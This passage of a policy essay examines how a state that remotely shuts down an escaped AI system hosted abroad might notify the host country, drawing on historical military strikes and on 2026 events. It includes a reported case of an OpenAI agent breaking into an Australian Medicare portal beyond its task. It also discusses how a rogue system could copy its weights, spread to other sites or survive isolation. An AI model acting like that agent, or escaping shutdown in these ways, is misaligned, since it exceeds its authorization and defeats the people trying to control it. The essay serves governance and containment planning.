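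That is the hardest part of the claim to verify. The developer's engineers could confirm that their model is missing, though B may not trust them either if they are from a country friendly to C. If the customer paid with a stolen card and no human answers the phone, B has some reason to believe the story, although an ordinary criminal would leave the same traces.

The fingerprint would be better evidence. It is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, and identical files always give the same string. If B's police find a matching file on the disk, they know the developer's model is there without C sending them a copy. However, changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint, so a system that had altered its own weights would not match. B would also need access to the disk first, so this check will usually come after the machines are off. A match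 could still persuade B to keep them off and look for more copies.

The method is the item C would least like to include. B's technicians have a good reason to want it, because they may find several foreign intrusions in the data center and need to know which one is C's. But once B knows how C gets into the management software, it can tell the operator to close the gap. If B said no, C would then lose its access to this data center, and perhaps to every other one that uses the same software.

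## The case for acting first and telling the host afterwards

Country C can tell country B about the shutdown later, but it cannot take back a warning. If B is angry about hearing late, C can apologize, explain itself and pay for the damage. But if a warning reaches the operator and someone copies the weights to a computer that C cannot find, C may have no way to undo the copying.

The argument is strongest when a single escaped copy would defeat the purpose, since one complete copy of the weights is enough to run the whole system again. C therefore needs the chance of a leak to be very small, and each person who hears the warning adds to it. If B has to consult thirty officials, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of letting the news reach the operator, the chance of at least one leak is about 45 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, it is still 26 percent. These figures are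 invented, but they show why C might stay silent even if it trusts almost everyone in B's government. If copying takes minutes, even an hour's notice would give the operator time to finish.

Acting first also means that B cannot refuse, and it protects C's way into the machines, as the Pentagon argued in 2016. Some people who dislike unannounced operations accept part of this case. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, a commentary by a former head of a firm that tested the defenses of NATO governments, strongly opposes American plans to use private companies for such operations. But it concedes, without giving examples, that some governments leave requests for legal help unanswered for years and others respond by warning the target.

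The argument depends on C being able to stop the system by itself. If C can reach only half of the machines, shutting them down alerts whoever controls the other half. The argument also depends on there being no complete copy elsewhere. If the operator has already made a backup abroad, surprise is much less useful, and C might gain more from the help of B's police. Finally, C has to be right about the target, because B gets no chance to correct a mistake before C shuts the machines down.

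### Why secrecy before the action rarely justifies silence after it

Most of these reasons for secrecy no longer apply once the machines stop, because the operator can see that they are off and it is too late for B to refuse. C may still want to keep its method secret so it can use it again, but it can tell B everything else.

C has a better reason for staying silent if it still has other copies to disable. If it has found copies in three countries and has disabled only one, a notice to the first host could reach whoever runs the other two. That would justify waiting until C has disabled those as well, which might take hours, but it would not justify never telling anyone.

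C might also hope that doubt about who was responsible will restrain B, as the survey experiments suggest. But B may identify C after months of investigation, and could then resent the concealment as well as the intrusion.

Permanent silence could also undo the shutdown. If technicians in the data center think they have an ordinary fault, they will try to fix it and, if they succeed, restart the AI system. C needs someone in B to tell the technicians to leave those machines off. A private message to B's government would be enough, and B could then decide what to tell the public.

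The case for notice is weakest when B's government runs the system itself, because the government would restart the machines whatever C told it. Even then, a message might persuade B that the shutdown was not the start of a wider attack.

### The Abbottabad raid

The clearest example of this approach is the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, in May 2011. Special forces flew from Afghanistan to a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, close to the country's main military academy. The United States did not tell Pakistan beforehand. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, told Time magazine that officials had decided that working with the Pakistanis could jeopardize the mission because "they might alert the targets." A single sympathetic officer could have done so, even if the rest of the Pakistani government had kept the secret.

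John Brennan, the White House counterterrorism adviser, said that the United States contacted Pakistan only after all its aircraft had left Pakistani airspace. Pakistan's foreign ministry said that the Pakistani air force had sent up jets by then. Because of the delay, Pakistani pilots spent some time looking for unidentified intruders. Afterwards Admiral Mike Mullen, the senior American military officer, called Pakistan's army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, and President Obama called President Asif Ali Zardari before announcing the raid on television. Obama wrote in his memoir, *A Promised Land*, that Kayani asked Washington to explain the raid publicly as soon as possible, to help Pakistan manage its public's reaction. A prompt explanation was therefore useful even to a host that had been unable to prevent the action.

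Pakistan's foreign ministry objected to the "unauthorized unilateral action" and said it must not become a precedent. Parliament condemned the raid and called for a review of relations with the United States. Pakistan sent many American military trainers home. Partly in response, the United States held back about $800 million in military aid in July, more than a third of the yearly total. Pakistan also arrested Shakil Afridi, a doctor who had helped the CIA by running a vaccination campaign in the town. A court later sentenced him to 33 years in prison, officially for links with militants.

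Some cooperation continued, and within weeks Pakistan let American officials question bin Laden's widows and search the house. It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the lack of notice. Relations were already poor because a CIA contractor had shot two men dead in Lahore in January. A more serious break came in November, when NATO aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at the Afghan border and Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes for about seven months. Pakistan reacted more severely to those deaths than to the unannounced raid, which suggests that the harm an operation does may matter more to a host than when it is told.

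Nobody knows whether a warning would have leaked. American officials said they had no evidence that Pakistan's senior leaders knew where bin Laden was. A Pakistani inquiry mostly blamed incompetence, though it did not rule out help from individuals. The decision not to warn Pakistan was reasonable given what American officials knew, but the raid's success does not show that secrecy was necessary.

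The raid differs from the AI case mainly because it left little to do the next day. The soldiers had one target, bin Laden, and could confirm that they had killed him. They also took his computers and storage devices. If C shuts machines down remotely, the disks stay in B, and C will need B's police to seize them when B is angriest. On the other hand, a remote shutdown would put no foreign troops in B and would probably hurt far fewer people. The United States had military aid that Pakistan wanted, whereas a smaller acting state might have little to offer B afterwards.

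### Late notice about an AI system

In 2026 OpenAI was late in telling Australia about a break-in by one of its AI agents. On June 18 (early on June 19 in Canberra), an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age's timeline of documents released in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of past agent activity. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10.

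For most of those twelve weeks, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. But it then waited another four weeks, which a prompt sender would not have done. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that its response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and said the company had learned that it is better to tell people something has happened even when information is incomplete.

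The notice also went to the wrong place. OpenAI emailed it at 2:42 a.m. to an address where the public reports security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had a 24-hour security center, but staff checked this inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on September 19, nine days after the email arrived.

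The public reaction was harsh for an incident that the government called low impact. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern", and that a Senate inquiry asked Altman to appear. Reuters also cites technology policy experts who thought the breach could add pressure to Australia's relations with the United States, although the American government had not carried it out.

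In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It also planned a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach would have angered Australians even if OpenAI had reported it the same day, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much of the response was due to the delay. But Albanese and the inquiry both treated the delay as a separate complaint.

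The comparison with a shutdown is limited. OpenAI was giving notice of an accidental intrusion and had not disabled anything. A company also depends on a country's customers and regulators in a way that a foreign government may not. OpenAI could wait because nobody in Australia had noticed anything, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. In country B, people would notice immediately that the machines had gone off, so C could not spend four weeks establishing the facts before B suspected anything.

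The timeline also gives some support to acting first. After opening the email, Services Australia took four days, including a weekend, to confirm a weakness in its own system, even though OpenAI had described it. If B took that long to act on an advance warning, the AI system would keep running for those four days. But nothing in OpenAI's email suggested an emergency, so B would probably move faster after a call from a foreign minister.

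### An American program with no rule on notice

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on August 12, 2026, creates a standing program for acting on computers in other countries. It lets vetted American companies break into, disrupt or destroy the computer systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. One official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), describes the targets as organizations that "operate in foreign jurisdictions", so most operations would probably involve a host state.

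Shutting down servers in a data center would fit the memorandum's definition of a permitted operation. But the target has to be a foreign group that commits crimes against Americans or American interests, so the program would not obviously cover an AI system that no one controls. It could cover a gang that was renting servers to run an AI system.

The critic quoted earlier claims that the memorandum provides no way to notify an affected state and names nobody for a foreign ministry to contact. The published text supports him. It requires a company to alert the program's coordination center if an operation exceeds its approved limits, and its three examples all involve American people or computers. The company must also report an imminent attack on American critical infrastructure, or signs that an operation may kill people or amount to a use of force. In each case the center then notifies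 the Justice Department, but no clause provides for notifying the country that hosts the computers.

The gap may be smaller in practice. The memorandum has a classified annex and requires the program to comply with the international obligations of the United States. It also makes the State Department one of the agencies that must check planned operations for conflicts with their own work, so a diplomat could at least raise the question of notice. Officials had until October 11 to write detailed procedures, which might contain a rule on notice. According to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the government was still looking on October 15 for people to lead the program. The critic accepts that a foreign government could call Washington through an embassy. But it would first have to work out that Washington was responsible.

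He also predicts that the program will make foreign cyber response teams share less. Companies abroad that rent out servers often take criminal sites down within hours of a researcher's request, because they trust that the researcher is not working for a government. If they lose that trust, the United States could lose help in many cases unrelated to the program. The program is too new to test this prediction. C might still expect a similar loss if it made a habit of acting first, even if each host forgave the shutdown on its territory.

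### What the notice should contain

One advantage of a notice sent after the action over a warning is that C can prove it is responsible. C can give the second at which each machine stopped, and B can compare those times with the data center's records. The table below compares what else B would need with what OpenAI's email to Services Australia contained, according to Information Age.

| Part of the notice | What B could do with it | What OpenAI's email contained |
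|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Stop looking for another culprit | OpenAI's name and the fact that one of its models was responsible |
| What C disabled | Concentrate on those machines | The kinds of files and settings the model had read, and a test file it had created |
| What C left alone | Keep other services running | A finding of no evidence that the model reached patient records, deleted data or kept its access |
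| Evidence of the emergency | Decide whether to keep the machines off | An offer of supporting evidence |
| How to restore service safely | Restart the hospital's records without restarting the AI system | A description of the weakness, with no reported repair steps |
| A contact | Get answers quickly | An offer to brief security staff |
| An offer of compensation | Help customers who lost service | No reported offer |

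If C uses a contractor, the notice should say that C's government ordered the shutdown. The critic of the American program points out that the injured state may otherwise retaliate against the company by seizing its local assets or charging its staff, even though the company cannot negotiate for the government that hired it.

A diplomat is more likely to leave out the instructions for restoring service than any other part, but an engineer will want them first. They should list the machines to keep disconnected, ask B to copy the disks before anyone restarts the machines, and identify which backups might contain the weights, if C knows. B will also want to know whether C has left any of its software behind. If C refuses to answer, B's technicians may have to rebuild every machine in the building, including the ones C never touched.

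The contact should be a person who can answer technical questions at any hour. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the planned US-China AI incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. C's telephone line would probably need them too, because an embassy duty officer will not know which racks are safe to restart.

Compensation matters partly because C's admission could cost innocent customers their insurance. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* explains that many cyber insurance policies exclude state-backed attacks. Under some common wordings, the main test is whether the government of the country where the computers are located blames a state for the attack. If B announced that C was responsible, an insurer would have a reason to refuse a claim from the hospital. The commentary adds that the exclusion does not apply automatically,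 but the hospital might have to go to court to find out whether it does. C could offer to pay for such losses without admitting to breaking the law.

### Why the first hour matters

By the time C calls, B may already be investigating an outage. The technicians' job is to get everything running again, and some data centers automatically restart failed jobs on other machines. Within an hour, someone could restore last night's backup and bring the AI system back with it. Restarting the machines could also overwrite records that show where the system sent copies of itself.

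Meanwhile, B's cyber agency will be looking for an attacker. It may disconnect other networks as a precaution, which could interrupt more services than the shutdown did. A minister may blame a neighboring country on television and then find it embarrassing to withdraw the accusation. C can prevent some of this only if its message arrives before B's officials have committed themselves to a response.

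The first message can therefore be short. C needs to say that it is responsible, identify the machines that must stay off, and give a number to call. The evidence and the offer of compensation can follow the same day. Kwon similarly concluded from the Medicare case that partial information early is better than a full account late. C should phone both B's round-the-clock security center and its foreign ministry, and have the message ready in B's language before it acts.

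C should also check that every machine on its list has stopped before it calls the host. If some are still running, the call is a warning, and whoever controls them may have a few minutes to act on it.

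## Partial warnings and notice given as the action begins

Between telling country B everything beforehand and calling once the machines have stopped, country C has two other options. It can give an early warning that omits some details, or notify B while the shutdown is under way. Governments have done both before missile strikes, and their experience gives some idea of what a limited message can achieve.

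### What C can hold back

C can limit who hears, what they learn, when they learn it, and whether they may object.

| What C limits | Example | What the limit protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears | C tells only the head of B's cyber agency | Fewer people could leak the news | The engineer who sees the machines fail may know nothing |
| What they learn | C says "a data center in your country" and no more | The exact target and C's way in | B cannot check the claim or protect the hospital's records |
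| When they learn it | C calls ten minutes beforehand | Little time remains to copy the weights | Little time remains for B to help |
| Whether they may object | C informs B and does not ask | B cannot stop the action | B's goodwill, and any claim that B consented |

Telling fewer people can make a leak much less likely. In the earlier invented example, cutting the number of officials from thirty to three would lower the chance of a leak from 45 percent to about 6 percent. But three people cannot do much checking, and if they are all ministers, they may not know what to check.

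Leaving the site out of a warning probably protects less than it seems to. An operator that knows it is running something dangerous can guess that the warning is about its own building, and so can an AI system that has been breaking into banks. The omission mostly keeps innocent people, such as the hospital's technicians, from knowing whether the warning applies to them.

A short lead time can still prevent a misreading, but it rules out most of the other help that B could give.

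In December 2019 the United States gave Iraq notice of strikes on its territory but no say in whether they went ahead. The targets were bases of Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia that the United States suspected of a deadly rocket attack. Iraq's prime minister, Adel Abdul-Mahdi, said that the American defense secretary had phoned him about half an hour beforehand, according to Arab News' *US strikes hit Iraqi militia blamed in contractor's death*. Abdul-Mahdi asked him to cancel the strikes, but the United States went ahead. The International Crisis Group records that Iraq's president called the action a violation of sovereignty and that Iraq's security council said it would have to review relations with the United States. The strikes would have angered Iraq even without the call, but the call gave Abdul-Mahdi just enough time to refuse, so he could say afterwards that the United States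 had overridden him.

### Pakistan, August 1998

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later, American ships in the Arabian Sea fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan, hoping to kill Osama bin Laden. The missiles had to cross Pakistan. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons that May, and Pakistani officers might have mistaken the missiles for an Indian attack.

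Samuel Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, later told the 9/11 Commission that he had not warned Pakistan earlier because he did not trust its army to keep the secret from the Taliban, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Taliban were sheltering bin Laden and had close ties to the army. Instead, General Joseph Ralston, the second most senior American officer, had dinner with Pakistan's army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, and told him what the missiles were as they were heading into Pakistani airspace.

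Pakistan therefore had almost no lead time. The United States told it nothing until the missiles could no longer be kept secret, then told the person best placed to stop a mistaken response. Pakistan did not treat the missiles as an Indian attack, but nobody can know whether it would have reacted differently without the dinner.

It is less clear whether the target benefited. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* says that the missiles killed 20 to 30 people in the camps and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. Officials in Washington speculated that someone in Pakistan had warned him or the Taliban. Berger doubted it because the missiles apparently also killed several Pakistani intelligence officers, whose colleagues would surely have moved them if they had known of the strike. That is a good argument against an organized warning, but a single official who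 did not know about those officers could still have sent one.

In any case, Ralston's message is an unlikely source of a leak. If bin Laden left hours before the missiles arrived, he left before Karamat heard about them. Any leak would have had to come earlier, perhaps from an official who guessed why Ralston was visiting. An acting state that gives notice in person runs the same risk, because the messenger's arrival may hint at what is coming.

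Pakistan was also only a country the missiles flew over, not the host state. The United States therefore needed nothing from Karamat except restraint, whereas C would need help from B's police the next morning.

### Syria, April 2017

In April 2017, the United States blamed the Syrian government for a nerve gas attack and fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, a Syrian airfield that Russian forces also used. The American military told the Russians about the strike beforehand, over a telephone line the two countries had set up to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. *U.S. Strike Designed to Deter Assad Regime's Use of Chemical Weapons* (Ferdinando, 2017) reports that officials said they did this to avoid any misinterpretation. The Pentagon also said planners had tried to reduce the danger to Russians and Syrians at the base.

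The exact lead time is uncertain because the Pentagon said only that it gave notice "in advance of the strike". According to *Russian Air Defense and the US Strike on Al-Shayrat*, Russian air defenses could not have detected the launches, which took place south of Crete. Without the warning, the Russians would probably have learned of the missiles only as they neared the Syrian coast. Nobody has published the message, so it is hard to say what the United States withheld. The Russians must have learned roughly where the missiles would fall, or the warning could not have protected them. They got no chance to object. TIME reported that Secretary of State Rex Tillerson said, "We sought no approval from Moscow."

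The message had the effect the Pentagon wanted, and Russian forces did not respond as if they were under attack. Moscow still condemned the strike as a breach of international law and announced that it was pulling out of the agreements on avoiding collisions in the air, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Told Russia About Syria Raid in Advance* (2017). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. missile strike in Syria dashes hope of improving ties with Russia* (2017) noted that the United States had apparently sent its warning over the same hotline that Russia now wanted to close. A state that uses a safety channel to announce an attack may find the channel closed when it next needs it.

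Several signs suggest that the warning reached Syria, Russia's ally and the target. Geo News' *Syria was warned of US strike threat* (2017) reports that a Syrian military source told AFP the armed forces had learned of the expected bombardment "hours" before it and moved a number of planes, including some from Shayrat. The New Arab described a video showing some jets outside their shelters, possibly because the Syrians expected an attack. In RUSI's *Russia vows to strengthen Syrian air defences after US strike* (2017), the analyst Justin Bronk said the Russians would have passed the warning on immediately.

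None of this proves a leak. Bronk was reasoning about what Russia would do, and the Syrian source did not say who had given the warning and had a reason to make the losses sound small. Syrian commanders might simply have expected retaliation for the gas attack. Still, all three accounts are consistent with a leak, and the Syrians would probably have noticed if Russia had moved its own people off a shared base.

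The strike still did a lot of damage. American officials believed it destroyed about 20 aircraft, which The Moscow Times' *Syria Transfers Aircraft to Russian Base Following Trump Strike* puts at roughly a fifth of Syria's working military jets. The United States could therefore lose some surprise and still get much of what it wanted. C could not count on that, because an operator could preserve the system by saving one complete copy of the weights.

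The Moscow Times also reports, citing an unnamed military source, that Syria then moved most of its remaining planes to a base leased to Russia. The operator of an AI system could respond to a shutdown similarly, by moving its spare copies to a country where C would be afraid to act.

### Iraq, January 2020

This is the only one of the three cases that involved a message to a true host state. Early on January 8, 2020, Iran fired 22 missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American and other foreign troops, in retaliation for the American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iraq's prime minister said he had received a verbal message from Iran shortly after midnight. Dawn's *Iraq says Iran informed it of imminent missile attack on US forces* quotes his office as saying that the response "had begun or would begin shortly" and that Iran would hit only places where American forces were,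 though Iran did not name the places.

That wording could mean there was no advance notice at all, and the statement doesn't give the exact time of the call. A second call came from the United States as the missiles were landing, according to Courthouse News. The prime minister's office said it had immediately told Iraqi commanders to take precautions and that no Iraqi forces had been hurt.

Withholding the locations hid little, because Iraqi commanders knew where the Americans were. It may have helped everyone, because Iraq could protect its soldiers at all such bases without Iran revealing which ones it would hit. Iraq understood that Iran was not starting a war against it. The Nation reported that Iraq still rejected the attack as a violation of its sovereignty.

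The American troops may have benefited too. None died, although more than a hundred were later diagnosed with brain injuries. The United States had its own means of detecting an attack, so it is hard to tell how much the message to Baghdad helped. It is unclear from the Iraqi statement whether Iraqi commanders passed the warning to the Americans at their bases.

Iran may have been content with that result. It wanted to show that it had answered Soleimani's death, and it could do so without killing many Americans and starting a larger war. An acting state that has to stop every copy of an AI system could not accept a weaker effect in exchange for a calmer reaction. The 2020 message is therefore decent evidence that a vague, last-minute notice can reassure a host, but it provides little evidence about whether C could tolerate the leak.

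### Qatar, September 2025

Notice meant to arrive just as an attack begins can easily come too late, because the sender has only minutes to deliver it. On September 9, 2025, Israel attacked Hamas officials in Doha, Qatar. According to Michigan Public (2025), President Trump said that he had told his envoy Steve Witkoff to warn Qatar as soon as he heard about the strike, but that the warning came too late to stop it. Qatar's prime minister said there had been no warning. He said the strike came at 3:46 p.m. and the first American call at 3:56, according to Bernama's *Qatar PM Denies Claims of US Prior Notification Before Israeli Attack* (2025).

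Israel National News, citing the Israeli broadcaster KAN, gives a possible reason for the delay. The Pentagon reportedly alerted the White House only after detecting missiles heading for Qatar. Witkoff then called the prime minister, who didn't answer. He tried the prime minister's deputy, and news of explosions in Doha arrived while they were speaking. Qatar's own accounts also differ slightly. Kurdistan24's *Qatar Denies U.S. Advance Israeli Strike Warning* quotes the foreign ministry spokesman as saying the call came as the explosions sounded, not ten minutes later.

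The United States was passing on news of someone else's attack, so it had less control over the timing than C would. Even so, the contrast with 1998 is useful, because Ralston was already sitting opposite the man he had to tell, whereas Witkoff depended on someone answering the phone.

A message at 3:46 would probably not have prevented a quarrel, because Qatar objected to the bombing of its capital itself. But it would have spared the United States an argument about whether it had sent one. *Israel apologizes for its attack on Qatar* (2025), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Israel's prime minister apologized three weeks after the attack in a three-way call with Trump.

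### Telling one person in country B

The simplest restricted warning for a data center is a call to one person in B's government, without telling the operator. C should probably choose someone who can prevent the wrong reaction, as Karamat could. In B that might be the head of the cyber agency, who commands the duty officers and could have an order ready for them when the machines fail. A president might be better placed to give consent, but would have to ask someone else whether the claim was true.

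If the operator is honest, leaving it out means losing the help of engineers who know what else runs on the machines. The agency head could partly make up for this by checking government records for hospitals and other important customers at that data center. This is slower and less reliable than asking the operator, but it need not reveal what is about to happen.

The official who takes the call also runs a political risk. If the hospital loses service, parliament will want to know why an official who knew beforehand told no colleagues. C could lower that risk by agreeing to say publicly that it had insisted on secrecy. The choice of recipient matters even more in a divided government, because the finance ministry that owns part of the data center may see the call as a plot between C and the cyber agency.

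### A general alert and the alarm it can cause

C could instead warn B that it will act against some data center without saying which. Iran did something like this publicly in 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Iran Threatens to Attack Apple, Google, and Other US Tech Firms*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies and said their sites in the region could expect destruction from 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1. They advised employees to leave and residents to stay at least a kilometer away. They did not identify the buildings. Pattanaik (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* that a strike damaged Amazon's cloud operations in Bahrain a day after the threat. The Guards later pointed out they had given a warning, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026).

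Drones had already damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain at the start of March, and the company had told customers to move their workloads to other regions immediately, according to W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*. Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* reports that Amazon also helped them move. Because customers already had good reason to leave, the added effect of the public alert cannot be measured. But Amazon's response does show how a respectable operator reacts to a general danger, by moving as much as possible out of the country.

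That was no great loss for Iran, and may have been welcome, but it would be close to the worst outcome for C. If every data center in B started sending customers' files abroad, the weights could leave with them, and B's telecom companies would find it harder to spot one suspicious transfer among thousands.

A private alert to B's government would be less likely to cause an exodus, but it could still cause more alarm than giving no warning. Suppose C says only that it will disable "a data center" this week. B has to consider that the target could be the one that runs its tax system or the one that its army uses. It might disconnect networks that C never meant to touch, or decide that C is making a threat. It might also mistake an ordinary power failure that week for C's work.

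This objection is sound when the host cannot fill in what the message leaves out. Iraq could in 2020, because everyone knew about Soleimani's death and the location of the American bases. B might have no idea that an AI system was loose. C can make a vague warning less frightening by stating the limits of the action precisely. It could name services it will not touch, such as hospitals and military networks, and promise a second message when it has finished. It also has to tell B if it cancels the action, or B will stay on alert needlessly. If C cannot tell B what is safe, it would probably do better to wait and call as the action begins.

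### A message timed to the first loss of service

C could give simultaneous notice by sending its message when the first machine stops. The alarm caused by the outage would then last minutes, and B would know whom to call before it blamed anyone else.

Giving notice as the action begins conflicts with the earlier advice to check that every machine has stopped before calling, because some machines may still be running when the message goes out. The extra risk is limited because an operator that watches its own equipment will see the first failure anyway. The message should therefore reveal no more about the target than B can already learn from that failure. C can say that it is responsible and will explain within the hour, without adding that it plans to shut down the next row of machines.

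C also needs a recipient who is sure to be available. It could arrange a video meeting with B's cyber agency on some ordinary subject, much as Ralston arranged a dinner. That would work once or twice, but then B's officials would worry whenever C asked for a meeting. A permanent channel would make the pretext unnecessary. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI incidents, but according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, it is unclear what counts as an incident and who would staff each end. The newspaper also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that a deliberate attack is not under way. C's problem would be harder, because the shutdown would be deliberate and C would have to explain why B should not treat it as hostile.

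A message sent as the action begins cannot give the hospital time to switch to its backups. C needs to find out for itself whether lives depend on the machines, or tell someone in B sooner.

### Cutting the connections first

C could also act in stages. It would first cut the suspect machines' connections to the outside world but leave the machines on. It would then tell B what it had done and why, and wait for B's answer before disabling anything else.

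Cutting the network may shrink the dilemma because it makes a leak less useful. A lead time is safe if it is shorter than *d* + *m*, where *d* is the time a leak takes to arrive and *m* is the time its recipient needs to copy the weights. The copying time *m* may be short over a working network, but once the network is cut, someone would have to enter the building, find the right disk and carry it out. B's police can watch a door more easily than they can search a country's internet traffic. C can therefore give B hours to check the claim, rather than perhaps only minutes.

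Cutting the connections also stops the break-ins at C's banks, and it is easy to reverse if C turns out to be wrong. The machines would keep running, so B's investigators could examine them, whereas switching the power off would erase whatever the system held only in working memory.

The idea is consistent with Gruetzemacher, who lists network infrastructure among the five things an AI system needs to operate globally. But he also notes that some of the five are enough for a system to survive locally. An isolated system could keep running in the data center, and if it controlled anything in the building, such as the cooling or the door locks, it could still cause trouble there.

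The first stage works only if C knows where the system is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes an optimistic scenario in which a rogue system has spread to only a few data centers that the authorities can easily find, and a pessimistic one in which copies are running on many people's home computers. Cutting off one building would achieve little in the pessimistic scenario. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping one instance of a system stops the wider activity only if the other parts depend on it or can be interrupted too. A copy elsewhere might also notice that it had lost contact with the one in B and treat this as a warning.

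C could also miss a connection. The data center may have a satellite link, or a private cable to another of the operator's sites. A technician could plug a mobile phone into a server.

Automatic recovery is a less obvious problem. Mike Chapple, an IT professor, told Fortune (2026) that Amazon generally sets up its services so that other data centers in the same zone can take over from a lost one. If the operator in B uses a similar arrangement and has stored a recent copy of the customer's files at a second site, isolating the first site could make the AI system start up at the second. C would have to block the recovery at the same moment or get someone in B to block it within minutes, which brings back some of the original time pressure.

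The hospital may not gain much from the gentler method either. If its records are on the same machines, they will still exist, but doctors won't be able to reach them. C can avoid this only by isolating the suspect machines and leaving the others online, which requires better knowledge of the building.

Finally, C might lose its own access. It reaches the management software over the internet, so if it cuts every connection, it can no longer send the machines commands. If it leaves a path open for itself, the AI system might find that path. After a complete cut, C would have to depend on B for any further action. With a willing host that might be an advantage, because B could see that C had given up the power to go further alone. A host allied with the operator, however, would reconnect the cables.

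## Rules agreed before any emergency

Every kind of notice described so far leaves country B to decide, within minutes or hours, whether to believe country C and what to let it do. The two governments could settle much of this before an emergency. Under standing consent, B agrees that C may disable equipment in B if certain conditions hold. C agrees whom it will tell, when, and what it will pay for if it is wrong.

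Agreeing on rules in advance helps mainly by reducing *h*, the time the host needs. B has to check C's claim, debate whether to allow the action, and carry out its decision. Suppose these steps take two hours, ten hours and one hour, and the operator could receive a leak and copy the weights within six hours. Without an agreement, B needs thirteen hours, which is too long. If B's ministers have already settled the debate, B needs only three. These numbers are invented, but the debate inside the American government in 2016 took weeks, so this step could easily be the longest.

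### A memorandum between allies

In May 2008 the American and German defense ministries signed a memorandum on protecting computer networks. In 2016, US Cyber Command deleted Islamic State material from a server in Germany. Smeets (2019) points out in *NATO Allies Need to Come to Terms With Offensive Cyber Operations* that the deletion did not explicitly break the memorandum, which covered defending networks but not attacking them. An agreement to cooperate on AI safety could leave the same gap if it doesn't mention shutting down machines.

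Smeets proposes a second memorandum, covering operations that disrupt an adversary inside an ally's networks. It would set out how allies decide when to notify each other, how they communicate before and during an operation, and what technical systems and paperwork they need to keep exchanging information.

The allies would first agree on which factors matter and how much weight each deserves. Smeets lists six:

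- whether the state that wants to act is able to remove the threat
- how likely the action is to succeed
- how imminent and how large the threat is
- the risk of damage to others
- whether a government or a private company owns the network
- how certain it is that an adversary will use the network to achieve something of strategic importance

Some of these factors would favor C in the hypothetical, because it can switch off the machines within minutes, the break-ins at its banks are already under way, and a private company owns the data center. C's case would be weaker on likely success, because there may be copies elsewhere, and on damage to others if the hospital's records are in the same building. The last factor fits badly, because an escaped AI system may have no adversary behind it. An AI version of the memorandum could replace that factor with the degree of certainty that nobody can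 stop the system.

Smeets does not suggest weights for the factors or say which combination would let a state act before notifying its ally. He also concedes that a military might still act without consent, so the memorandum could reduce allies' concerns but not remove them. The memorandum therefore covers when to notify, and the allies would have to add any requirement for consent themselves.

Smeets leaves open whether the memorandum should cover all of NATO. A deal between two countries is easier to fit to what each is willing to share, but one across the alliance would leave adversaries fewer places to hide among allies that object to American operations. The allies also disagree about the law. In a later article for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, *NATO allies' offensive cyber policy*, he notes that the Netherlands and France treat sovereignty as a rule that binds states in cyberspace,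 whereas Britain holds that a remote cyber operation does not violate it. A memorandum could avoid this disagreement because the signatories need to agree only on what each will do.

He also worries that a disruptive operation can expose an ally's spies. In 2014 the security firm Kaspersky described a server in the Middle East on which at least five hacking groups had planted software. If one of them had disrupted the server, investigators would probably have found the others sooner. C's shutdown could have the same effect if a friendly intelligence service was secretly watching the data center, and C would not learn of that surveillance from a memorandum with B alone.

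### Intervention at sea

Shipping law has an older model. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and Britain eventually bombed the wreck to burn off its oil. Two years later governments adopted the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*. It lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship on the high seas if an accident puts the state's coast in grave and imminent danger of oil pollution. According to a summary by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, the convention took effect in 1975, and a later protocol extended it to other dangerous substances.

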